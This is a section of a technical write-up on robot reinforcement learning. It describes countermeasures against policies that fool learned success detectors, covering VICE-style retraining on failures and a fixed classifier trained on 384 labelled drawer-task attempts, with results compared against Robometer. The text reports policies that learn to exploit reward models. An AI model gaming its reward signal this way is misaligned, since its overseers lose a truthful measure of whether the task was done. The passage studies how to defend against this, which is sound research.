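### Retraining on the policy's own failures

The most direct remedy is to train the detector on the failures that it wrongly accepts. Justin Fu and colleagues published an early version of this idea, VICE, in 2018. VICE learns a success classifier from examples of the goal and, as training continues, treats the situations that the policy reaches as negative examples. If the policy finds a situation that fools the classifier, that situation soon appears among the negatives and stops earning reward. However, the policy's real successes also enter the training data as failures, as they can in the more recent system that relies on human confirmations.

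Outcome labels avoid that drawback. For the drawer task, *CriticHack* trained a small success classifier on 384 labelled attempts, 91 of them successes. Three quarters of the attempts came from policies in earlier experiments, including some that had already learned to exploit a reward model. The classifier then stayed fixed while new policies trained on its output.

Before training, the classifier gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.05, below the overall average of 0.12, so it passed the check. Over six runs in the second drawer study, training on its scores raised success by 15.8 points, while wrong-object failures fell by 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Training on Robometer's scores from the same starting policy had raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Multiplying the two scores worked no better on this task than using the classifier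 alone.

The classifier had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on labelled attempts at the same task, while Robometer had to judge the task from a general description. The labels came from the simulator. On a real robot, a person would have to provide them, and at ten seconds of active work per attempt, 384 labels would take a little over an hour. The resulting classifier would work for only one task, and someone would have to label more attempts if a policy later found a different trigger.
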